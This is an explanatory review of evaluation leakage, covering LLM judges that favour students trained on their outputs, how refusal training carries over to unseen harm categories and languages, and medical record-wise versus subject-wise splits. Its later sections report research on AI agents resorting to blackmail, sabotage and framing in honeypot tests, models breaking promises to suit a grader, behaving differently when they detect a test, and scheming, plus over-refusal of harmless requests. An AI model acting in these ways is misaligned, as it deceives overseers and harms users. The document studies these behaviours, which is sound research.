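WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, and AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The score is positive when judges give their own students higher win rates than the other judge does.

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave it only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the mean of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the mean of 54.05%. The leakage score is the average of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

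When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score nearly equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points, here 18.3. Each judge is therefore about 9 points from the midpoint between them. Each judge ranked its own student first, so this difference was enough to change the winner.

### How large the effect is

The table gives the leakage score in per cent, averaged over the two tests.

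| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The last row could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its student. But the score only measures how far the two judges disagree, so it would also be near zero if they shared a preference, such as for a polished style over what people want.

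Gemini seems to account for most of the effect. If each judge added a fixed number of points to its own student's win rate, the Mistral scores would imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Li and colleagues also had three people compare replies to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the judges' biases relative to these human choices followed the same order. A fixed bias doesn't fit the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though. Pairing it with GPT-4o gave 10.4% and with Gemini 11.8%, so Claude would have to favour its student in one pair and penalise it in the other.

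Li and colleagues then varied the relation between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
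| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the inheritance experiments, a student of the judge wrote the replies that trained a second student. The judge's style passed through two rounds of copying with little loss. For the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their low score may be partly due to weaker judging, because a judge that often chooses haphazardly shows less of any preference.

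All five rows come from the highest-scoring pair among the Mistral students, so they are better evidence of the order of the relations than of the effect's usual size. The size also depends on the judge's instructions. When Li and colleagues reworded those instructions, the same-model score on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

To test how the amount of synthetic data affects leakage, the researchers set the generator's share of the 30,000 replies to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% and filled the rest with text by people or by a variety of other models. The leakage score rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. A developer who takes only a small part of the training data from the judge therefore can't assume that the win rate is unaffected.

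### Replies carry more of a judge's taste than labels do

The tuning method made a large difference to the average score. It was 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% for DPO, and −2.7% for in-context learning, which puts four example replies in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The DPO score, 5.2%, is the most relevant to preference training. Li and colleagues suggest that it is lower than the 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning because learning from pairs reduces memorization. But their comparison changed the data as well as the method. The generator wrote the replies used for supervised fine-tuning but only chose between two replies for DPO, where the student had first trained on text written by people. A choice between two replies conveys much less about the judge's style than a whole reply does, so the lower score may have little to do with DPO itself. The 5.2% figure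 is the better guide when a judge model has only labelled the preference data, and 23.6% is better when it has also written the replies. Both figures come from one student model and one pair of judges.

The judges don't seem able to identify their own students' replies, since they did about as well as guessing or worse when Li and colleagues tested them. Each student's replies do have distinctive features, because a small BERT classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

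Style, formatting and wording all contribute to the trace. Another language model paraphrased the replies to remove one of these features at a time while keeping the meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. The effect was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming, where judges have more room for taste.

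Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, with the human votes on Arena. Three Vicuna models, which they describe as distilled from the GPT series, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena. With only three models, all from one project, the difference could easily be chance.

### What other researchers have found

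Later work supports the general mechanism, though most of it concerns judges and their own families and not students trained on a judge's replies.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's replies in 9,312 comparisons. They show that a common way of measuring family bias, checking whether a judge prefers its own family's replies to those of other families, is badly confounded by quality. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen replies because they are better. In their data, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' quality. They therefore kept the replies fixed and changed the judge, and found that a family's replies won 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the others. The leakage score of Li and colleagues avoids this error because it also holds the student fixed and changes the judge.

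Familiarity may explain much of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family, and that controlling for this predictability reduced the judges' bias toward their own family by 61%. A student model trained on a judge's replies probably also writes text that is predictable to the judge, which would produce preference leakage even if the judge didn't recognize the student's text.

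In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. The 1.27 average includes answers the judges had written themselves, so part of it is self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) is closer to the inheritance relation. It found that LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, tended to favour its successors, one of which had trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data.

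DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage from training data in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* and found none. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students on scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of five judges met the study's criterion for favouring the source of the training data. The criterion was strict because the bias had to appear with both models, and there were only 200 test scenarios. The judges also scored each reply separately on scales with few levels, which may make style matter less than it does when judges choose between two replies. The result is reason to doubt that leakage is universal, but it doesn't contradict the large effects in head-to-head comparisons.

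### Changing the judge

The obvious remedy is to evaluate with a judge that had no part in the training. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* for models that rank children's stories by how well they fit a culture. They used one judge for the training scores and a second judge from a different family for the final test scores, and never used the second to tune settings or decide when to stop training.

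*CoEval* (2026) removes any judge that comes from the same company as the model under test. This keeps family preference out of the score but doesn't prevent preference leakage in general. GPT-4o could still judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's replies. Preventing this requires a judge unrelated to both the model and its training data.

The company that made a judge is not a reliable guide to its biases, because the judge may have learned from another company's model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral judges on verdicts and explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, then tested the judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse reply. The judge trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts picked the better reply 26.9% of the time. The one trained on GPT-4's picked it only 18.2% of the time,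 although it did slightly better on ordinary tests. A developer who replaced GPT-4 with this second Mistral judge would therefore keep much of GPT-4's bias.

When researchers have changed the judge, their main conclusions have often held. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) compared two training methods and an untrained model, then scored them again with two judges that had given no training signal. The order of the win rates stayed the same in seven of eight conditions, and the exception was a difference of 0.005. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a judge from the agent's own model family was more lenient than an outside judge, but it measured a smaller improvement from optimising the agent's prompt (0.069, compared with 0.129). Leniency towards every version of a system cancels out when one version is compared with another. The difference between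 the two gains means little with only 12 tasks, but there is no sign that the family judge inflated the improvement.

A different judge may still share the training judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against one judge learned adversarial ways of writing that also scored highly on Arena-Hard.

Correcting the original judge is another option, but it takes human labels. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when they told the judge to be impartial, 18.7 when they paraphrased the replies, and 15.6 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. It fell substantially, to 7.3, only when they estimated the bias on similar comparisons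 with known human choices and subtracted it. This correction generalises only as far as the people who made those choices are representative, and if a developer uses the annotators who labelled the training data, training and evaluation again share annotators.

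## Does harmlessness carry over to topics and scenarios absent from training?

A test prompt can be new even though its topic appeared in training. A request for a text message to frighten a former flatmate and a request for a voicemail script to intimidate a witness may have no phrase in common, but a model that has learned to refuse the first will probably refuse the second, because both ask for a threat. If a developer trains on one and tests on the other, the result is poor evidence of how the model handles a request to counterfeit medicines. Searches for repeated or reworded prompts usually miss this kind of overlap.

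When developers claim that a model is harmless, they usually mean the claim to cover whatever people ask, including kinds of request that nobody thought to list. A topic that appears in both training and test data is therefore a source of leakage like any other, and it can raise the score.

### New questions on old topics

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, measured how close their test was to their training data. Over about a year, seven scholars in three teams collected questions on subjects from theology to medicine and finance, and wrote or chose answers that reflect Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They produced 2,782 example answers for supervised fine-tuning and 5,386 preference pairs. After the data were complete, each team's leader wrote 50 new questions for the test.

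None of the 150 test questions appears verbatim in the training data. Sencar and colleagues computed an embedding for every question and adjusted the embeddings so that two random training questions have a similarity of about 0. The median similarity between a test question and the nearest training question was 0.45, compared with 0.50 between a training question and the nearest other training question. The test questions are therefore almost as close to the training data as the training questions are to one another. After reading the test questions, the researchers judged six to be close rephrasings of training questions and calculated that dropping them would lower the win rate by at most two points.

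They added the new data to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model and compared it with the same model trained without them. The model fine-tuned on the example answers won 51.3% of judgements and the baseline won 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both failed. Also training on the preference pairs made little difference. The model trained on both beat the one that was only fine-tuned by 28.0% to 20.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.17).

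The gain varied widely between teams. The fine-tuned model won 80% of judgements on the first team's questions, 33% on the second's and 41% on the third's. The first team's test questions were slightly further from the training data than the other teams', so closeness to that data doesn't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the first team wrote half of the training questions and nearly all of its answers by hand, while the second team took 47% of its answers unchanged from language models, which would have given the model less new material to learn from. This is a guess, though, because there were only three teams.

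The test and the training data had people in common as well as topics. The three team leaders had shaped the framework, supervised the data and written the test questions, and they were the only judges. They often disagreed about individual questions (Fleiss' kappa was 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), although each preferred the trained models overall. The fine-tuned model's answers were more than twice as long as the baseline's, and longer answers tended to win. The result is decent evidence that the model answers new questions on these subjects more as these scholars would like. Its behavior on other subjects is untested. The training questions fall into nine topics, so Sencar and colleagues could test this by leaving out the 79 questions on economics and finance, retraining, and asking the model about interest and insurance.

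### Questions that training covered and questions it did not

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the two situations separately. They took questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They put half of the questions into training, each in 25 rewordings, and left out the rest. They then made eleven versions of the training data, raising the share of answers that followed the first group, p, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three language models on these versions, using five sequences of training methods.

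Their agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. A model that simply reproduced the mixture in its training data would have an agreement score equal to p. Preference strength is the distance between the agreement score and 50%. Averaged over the eleven mixtures, it would be 27.3 points for a model that reproduced each mixture exactly. Amplification is the number of points by which the model leans further towards the larger group than its training data did, and it is negative if the model leans less far or the other way.

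The table averages the results over the three models, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Preference strength, covered | Preference strength, uncovered | Amplification, covered | Amplification, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 35.5 | 21.2 | +11.7 | −3.3 |
| Education | 34.0 | 10.6 | +10.4 | −15.2 |
| Religion | 36.3 | 20.3 | +12.7 | −4.5 |

The models exaggerated the mixture they had learned from on covered questions, and moved in the same direction but usually not as far on uncovered ones. If 80% of the training answers followed one group, an amplification of +12 would mean 92% agreement with that group, and −15 would mean 65%. Only one of the nine combinations of model and group showed any amplification on uncovered questions, by 0.8 points.

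The agreement score also leaves out answers that match neither group. These made up at most 2.5% of answers to covered questions on average in all but two of the set-ups, but 8 to 19% of answers to uncovered questions. Counting them further lowers most of the scores on uncovered questions.

Liu and colleagues point out that developers may have good reason to cover every opinion question they can foresee. The covered score is the right one for those questions, since users will ask them in other words. The uncovered score is a better guide to questions nobody foresaw, but it may still be too favourable because both sets of questions came from the same surveys and used the same answer format. The split was also by question rather than topic, so two questions about gun laws could fall on opposite sides.

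A model can also pick up a view on a topic absent from its training data. When Liu and colleagues used their trained models as teachers, the student models picked up the teachers' leanings from data that contained no explicit opinion questions, so a topic search of that data would have found nothing.

### Refusing one kind of harm after learning about another

The equivalent experiment for harmful requests is to teach a model to refuse one category and test it on another. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. It fulfilled 92% of the requests they used from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful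 requests came from all the usual categories for the broad copies, and only from harassment or only from illegal activity for the narrow ones.

A larger language model had produced the safe responses by criticising and rewriting unsafe ones according to a written set of principles. Del Pinal and colleagues repeated the experiment with four sets of principles, three based on schools of ethics and one requiring the model to serve and defer to humans.

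A request can belong to two categories at once, such as a request for help harassing a neighbour with a weapon. The researchers therefore filtered the harassment data to remove anything that also concerned weapons, and the illegal-activity data to remove anything that also concerned misinformation. This let them use chemical and biological requests as a held-out category for the first group of narrow models, and misinformation requests for the second. The table gives the percentage of requests in these two categories that each model fulfilled. Before safety training, the figures were 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation.

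| Principles | Chemical and biological, after broad training | After harassment only | Misinformation, after broad training | After illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8.6 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Consequentialist | 13.8 | 31.9 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Duty-based | 7.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Subordinate to humans | 10.5 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 28.9 |

Much of the reduction in harmfulness carried over to topics absent from training. Averaged over the four sets of principles, training on harassment alone achieved two thirds of broad training's reduction on chemical and biological requests. Training on illegal activity achieved 86% of broad training's reduction on misinformation.

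But the models trained on harassment fulfilled 39% of the chemical and biological requests, compared with 6% of the harassment requests. A developer who tested them only on new harassment prompts would have reported a harm rate about a sixth of the rate for chemical and biological requests, which were held out of training. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because the broadly trained models fulfilled 10% of the chemical and biological requests and 4% of the harassment requests.

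Category names are a poor guide to how far a test is from training. The models trained on illegal activity fulfilled only 9% of the chemical and biological requests, slightly fewer than the broadly trained models. Del Pinal and colleagues had not removed weapons from that training data, and many requests about drugs or explosives also involve illegal activity. Without the filter, chemical and biological requests would have looked like a new category to which refusal transferred perfectly.

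The held-out test also changed the ranking. The consequentialist models did worst on chemical and biological requests after broad training but best after harassment training. The chemical and biological category has only 42 prompts, so the five-point gap between the virtue-ethics and consequentialist models after broad training is about two requests. The study used one small model with no prior safety training, so there was a lot of room for improvement. HarmBench also has no innocent requests, so the scores don't measure whether the models began to refuse harmless ones too.

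*BabelSafe* (2026) tests a narrower case, in which the rules that define what is unsafe are missing from training. The researchers removed a random 10% of the rules, along with all their examples, and then trained a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. On cases that fall under the missing rules, its F1 was 0.61. When the researchers put the relevant rule into the prompt, F1 rose to 0.75. The classifier therefore did poorly partly because it hadn't been given the rule. A company can fix that by stating the rule, but only if it has thought of it.

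### Languages and collections of requests

Refusal seems to carry over to new languages more easily than to new kinds of harm. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the dangerous words in English requests with labelled slots, translated the remaining text, and refilled the slots in each language. One English request can produce hundreds of variants, which a random split would scatter across the training and test sets. They therefore split by original request, putting 2,000 of the 2,500 requests into training with all their variants and the other 500 into the test set.

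A second test used HarmBench requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from training. The table shows the percentage of non-English requests that three models fulfilled before and after training.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 unseen languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

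The largest gap after training is 1.2 points, for Apertus, and most of it comes from two languages. Apertus still fulfilled 9.7% of requests in Zulu, down from 12.4%, and 6.9% in Hausa, down from 11.1%. Without those two, its average for unseen languages would be 1.4%. Several of the other unseen languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. Related languages can't be the whole explanation, since Apertus also did well in Basque and Georgian, which have no close relatives in the training data.

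A model can also become less harmless in a language that is in the training data. Olmo fulfilled 5.8% of the Amharic requests before training and 23.1% afterwards. It may have understood too little Amharic to fulfill more of them at first, and training may have improved its understanding. An average over 43 languages hides this increase.

The score also depended on whether the test requests came from the same collection as the training data. Before training, Apertus fulfilled 10.5% of the held-out requests from that collection and 10.3% of those from HarmBench. After training, it fulfilled 0.5% and 1.4%. Both rates are low, but the HarmBench rate is nearly three times the other, even though the split by original request was sound.

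Some of the gain in safety came from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues also filled the slots with harmless words, and Olmo's refusals of these HarmBench variants rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, while Apertus's fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. These rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but mislabeling can't explain Olmo's sevenfold rise on the same requests.

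The language of the training data also matters. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports training Llama 8B to refuse in each of eleven languages separately. Training in English gave the best protection across the other languages, and training in Latvian or Lithuanian gave the worst. Models trained in other languages also tended to be least safe in Latvian and Lithuanian. Safety classifiers may need only a few training languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes classifiers trained on two to twelve languages and tested on twenty. Their performance rose sharply from two training languages to four, then levelled off.

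### When a laboratory trains on scenarios like its own test

Anthropic has disclosed that it trained two released models on scenarios resembling one of its alignment tests. In 2025 the company published a set of honeypots, invented situations in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In the best known, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's models resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, the rate for Claude Opus 4.

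*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, describes how the researchers tried to stop this. They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, kept transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. For the next versions, they added instructions that led the model to explain its ethical reasons, then deleted those instructions before training. The last version used different situations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

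| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct | 30 | 15 |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct with reasons | 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The first attempt at training barely reduced misconduct on the honeypots, even though every example showed the model declining almost the same temptation. Later attempts nearly eliminated the misconduct. But training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misconduct on a held-out automated audit, which covers a broader range of behaviour. The model trained to give advice did better than the others on an older version of that audit.

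This is a striking result for data that look nothing like the test, but the two kinds of data also differed in how their answers were written. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped this step. Nobody seems to have rewritten the honeypot scenarios in the same way, so the advice data's advantage could come from better answers as easily as from being less like the test.

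Kutasov and colleagues state that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, and on that test alone it would have looked about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. In situations far from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than those models did.

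According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. That score is better evidence of generalization for the models that did not train on similar scenarios, but even then it isn't independent of the test. The researchers used the honeypots as a development set, trying many datasets to see which worked. Kutasov and colleagues note that the blackmail scenario could not have been in the pretraining data of Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, because both finished pretraining before Anthropic published it. Later models may well have trained on descriptions of it.

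New scenarios avoid these problems, at least until developers train against them. Anthropic has since tested models from six developers in new simulations where a model might protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague.

### From conversation to action

In the original failure, too, safety training in one format did not carry over to another. Kutasov and colleagues trace the failure to the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chat. That kind of training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it didn't prepare the Claude 4 models to act safely through tools such as an email account.

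To test the effect of format, the researchers took training conversations that contained harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools. The tools were of no use for the requests, but misconduct on the honeypots still fell slightly faster during training than it did with plain chat. Since the topics were the same, the change in format alone accounted for some of the reduction.

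Under some conditions, the effects of training on chat data can carry over to a model's actions, as the advice data show. Anthropic similarly reports that after a model had trained on documents describing its intended values, fine-tuning it on simple, single-turn conversations could improve its behaviour in complex tasks with tools.

Small details of a scenario can also affect how a model behaves. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar name made the model less likely to stay in the character it had learned in safety training. A developer who tests on scenarios held out from training but calls the AI "Claude" in all of them wouldn't notice this effect.

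### Scenarios that look like tests

Even two very different scenarios share a cue if the model can detect that it is being graded in both. It may then behave well because it has learned what graders reward. Every item in an ordinary test carries this cue, so splitting the scenarios by topic, language or format doesn't remove it. The cue is a form of leakage if the intended use includes work that nobody grades.

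A model that pursues a grader's approval will behave identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a coding task.

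They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

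The gaps are more informative than the rates. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they all discussed honesty and so primed the model for it. The promise task is also only one environment, and the trend was weaker in some of the others. OpenAI released none of these versions as a product. Still, the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time would probably have passed many new honesty scenarios so long as it believed that the grader favored honesty, and the other copy's results show that passing them would have proved little.

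The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model may treat a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a trap. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 decided that the contrast between grader and user was a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it is acting to suit a grader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39 to 42%. The models must therefore have taken some of those actions without mentioning a grader, although a few may have suited the grader by coincidence.

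Awareness of graders may also weaken safety training. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme (covertly pursue their own goals) and tested them in environments unlike those used in training. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They regard this as preliminary evidence that training can teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing its underlying preferences.

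What to test depends largely on how a company will use the model. If the company monitors every conversation and tells the model so, the test should measure good behaviour under observation. If the model will work for days on tasks that nobody can check, a developer would need to vary the model's beliefs about whether anyone is grading it, and what they reward, while keeping the scenario the same.

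## What did medicine learn from testing on new patients?

Medical researchers encountered group leakage when they began to diagnose diseases from phones and wearable sensors. One person can supply hundreds of short recordings, and many studies treat each recording as a separate example. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared record-wise splits of such data, which are random, with subject-wise splits, which are group-disjoint with patients as the groups.

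### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Saeb and colleagues explain the danger with four imaginary people. Two are healthy; one always walks at 1 metre per second and the other at 0.4. Two have Parkinson's disease; one always walks at 0.6 metres per second and the other at 0.2. There are ten recordings of each person, and a classifier must tell from walking speed alone who has the disease.

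The classifier scores 100% on a record-wise split. A test recording at 0.4 metres per second matches training recordings at the same speed, all from the slow healthy person, so the classifier labels it healthy. It has learned only which speed belongs to whom. On a subject-wise split, a rule that slow walkers have Parkinson's fails for the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so accuracy is roughly 50%. A classifier that copies the diagnosis of whoever walks at the closest speed scores 100% on the record-wise split but would get all four people wrong on the subject-wise split, because everyone's nearest match has the opposite diagnosis.

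Saeb and colleagues then used real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. The dataset has 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to identify each record's activity.

| People | Folds | Subject-wise error | Record-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 27% | about 2% |
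| 30 | 2 | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 | 30 | about 7% | about 2% |

The first row exaggerates the leakage because, with two people and two folds, the subject-wise model trained on one person while the record-wise model trained on both. In the last row, the subject-wise model trained on 29 people, so the two training sets were almost the same size. The gap there was about 5 points, still more than three times the error.

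Everybody performed all six activities, so recognising a person did not reveal the label. The classifier must have learned how particular people walk or climb stairs, though near-repeats, such as two records from the same walk, may also have helped. Preference data resemble this case more than the Parkinson's example, because one annotator also gives many different labels.

### More people, smaller gap

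To find out what drives the gap, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients with the formula

y(s, r, n) = a·β(s) + b·u(s, n) + c·v(s, r, n) + d·ε(n).

y is the value of feature n in record r from person s. β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is random variation from one person to the next, v is random variation from one record to the next, and ε is a random term that everyone shares. They fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, varied b and c between 0 and 2, and gave each person 100 records with ten features each.

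If c is 0, all of a person's records are identical, so under a record-wise split a classifier can answer almost perfectly by matching test records to the same person's training records. But if b is 2, the formula implies that even the best possible classifier would misdiagnose about 21% of new people.

With few people in the simulation, raising b alone greatly increased the subject-wise error but not the record-wise error. Saeb and colleagues also tested every classifier on ten further simulated people, and the subject-wise error was closer to the error on those people. The gap between the record-wise and subject-wise errors narrowed as the number of people in the simulation grew from 4 to 32, because the classifier could less easily tell them apart, but it had not closed at 32. The narrowing fits the earlier suspicion that a preference dataset dominated by 20 busy annotators is at more risk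 than one with thousands.

### How common the mistake is

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. Of these, 28 (45%) used a record-wise split. Those 28 had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the papers that used a subject-wise split. The papers studied different diseases with different devices, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often, which suggests that few readers noticed the problem with record-wise splits.

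The mistake is still common. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 papers that diagnose schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They found that 41 put the same people in both the training and test sets, and 34 used the whole dataset to choose features (14 did both). The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Six papers split the same data both with and without this overlap of people, a fairer comparison, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when the overlap was removed.

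Racz and Csukly also ran both splits themselves on three public datasets. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the record-wise to the subject-wise split.

| Method | 84 people, 1 minute each | 77 people, 100 seconds each | 28 people, 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition network | 4.0 | 12.8 | 28.3 |
| Decision trees | 13.2 | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| EEG foundation model | 13.0 | 29.4 | 25.2 |

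The 4-point fall could be due to chance (p = 0.10). All three methods lost the least on the dataset with the most people and the shortest recordings, as the simulation would predict, but three datasets are too few to establish a rule. The foundation model lost about as much as the decision trees even though it had already trained on a vast amount of other people's EEG, so broad pretraining evidently doesn't stop a model from exploiting a shared source.

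Other fields of medicine have the same problem. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (2025) reports that a record-wise split significantly inflated performance on a task that turned out to be very hard. Readers often can't tell which split a study used. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2026), a review of tests based on handwriting and drawing, found only four studies that explicitly reported a subject-wise split. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) found that studies which cut brain scans into slices or patches seldom reported whether they had kept each person's images together.

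### The dispute over splitting by patient

Two of the paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, thought its message was too simple. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents their views and the reply from Saeb and colleagues.

Cross-validation assumes that training and test records are independent and come from the same distribution. Little argued that a subject-wise split can violate the second assumption, because each person's records cluster around that person's own values and a held-out person's records therefore differ from the training set. In voice recordings from a Parkinson's study, the distribution of one feature differed between every held-out person and everyone else. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, so Little saw no dependence for a subject-wise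 split to remove.

The observation is correct, but it is a poor argument for splitting by record. Suppose each walker's speed varies at random around that person's own average. Successive recordings of a person are then uncorrelated, yet one labelled recording still reveals the diagnosis for all of that person's other recordings. The recordings are independent only if we know whose they are, and a doctor who meets a new patient has no labelled recordings of that patient. New patients differ from those in the training set, and the test should include that difference.

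Varoquaux makes the same distinction mathematically. Cross-validation estimates

E_train[ E_(y,X)[error] ],

the error averaged over possible training sets and over possible test records, where X is the data and y the label. Let Z be the identity of the patient. If the model is for new patients, the average must also run over Z, and all of a person's data belong on one side of the split. If the model will follow a patient it has already learned from, Z is fixed, and that person's data belong on both sides.

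Little also suggested that subject-wise error might be high because removing a person removes part of the pattern the model needs. That probably explains much of the 27% error with two people, but it explains much less of the error when the model trains on 29 people out of 30. A model that does well only when its training data includes a patient's own records will also do badly on the next new patient.

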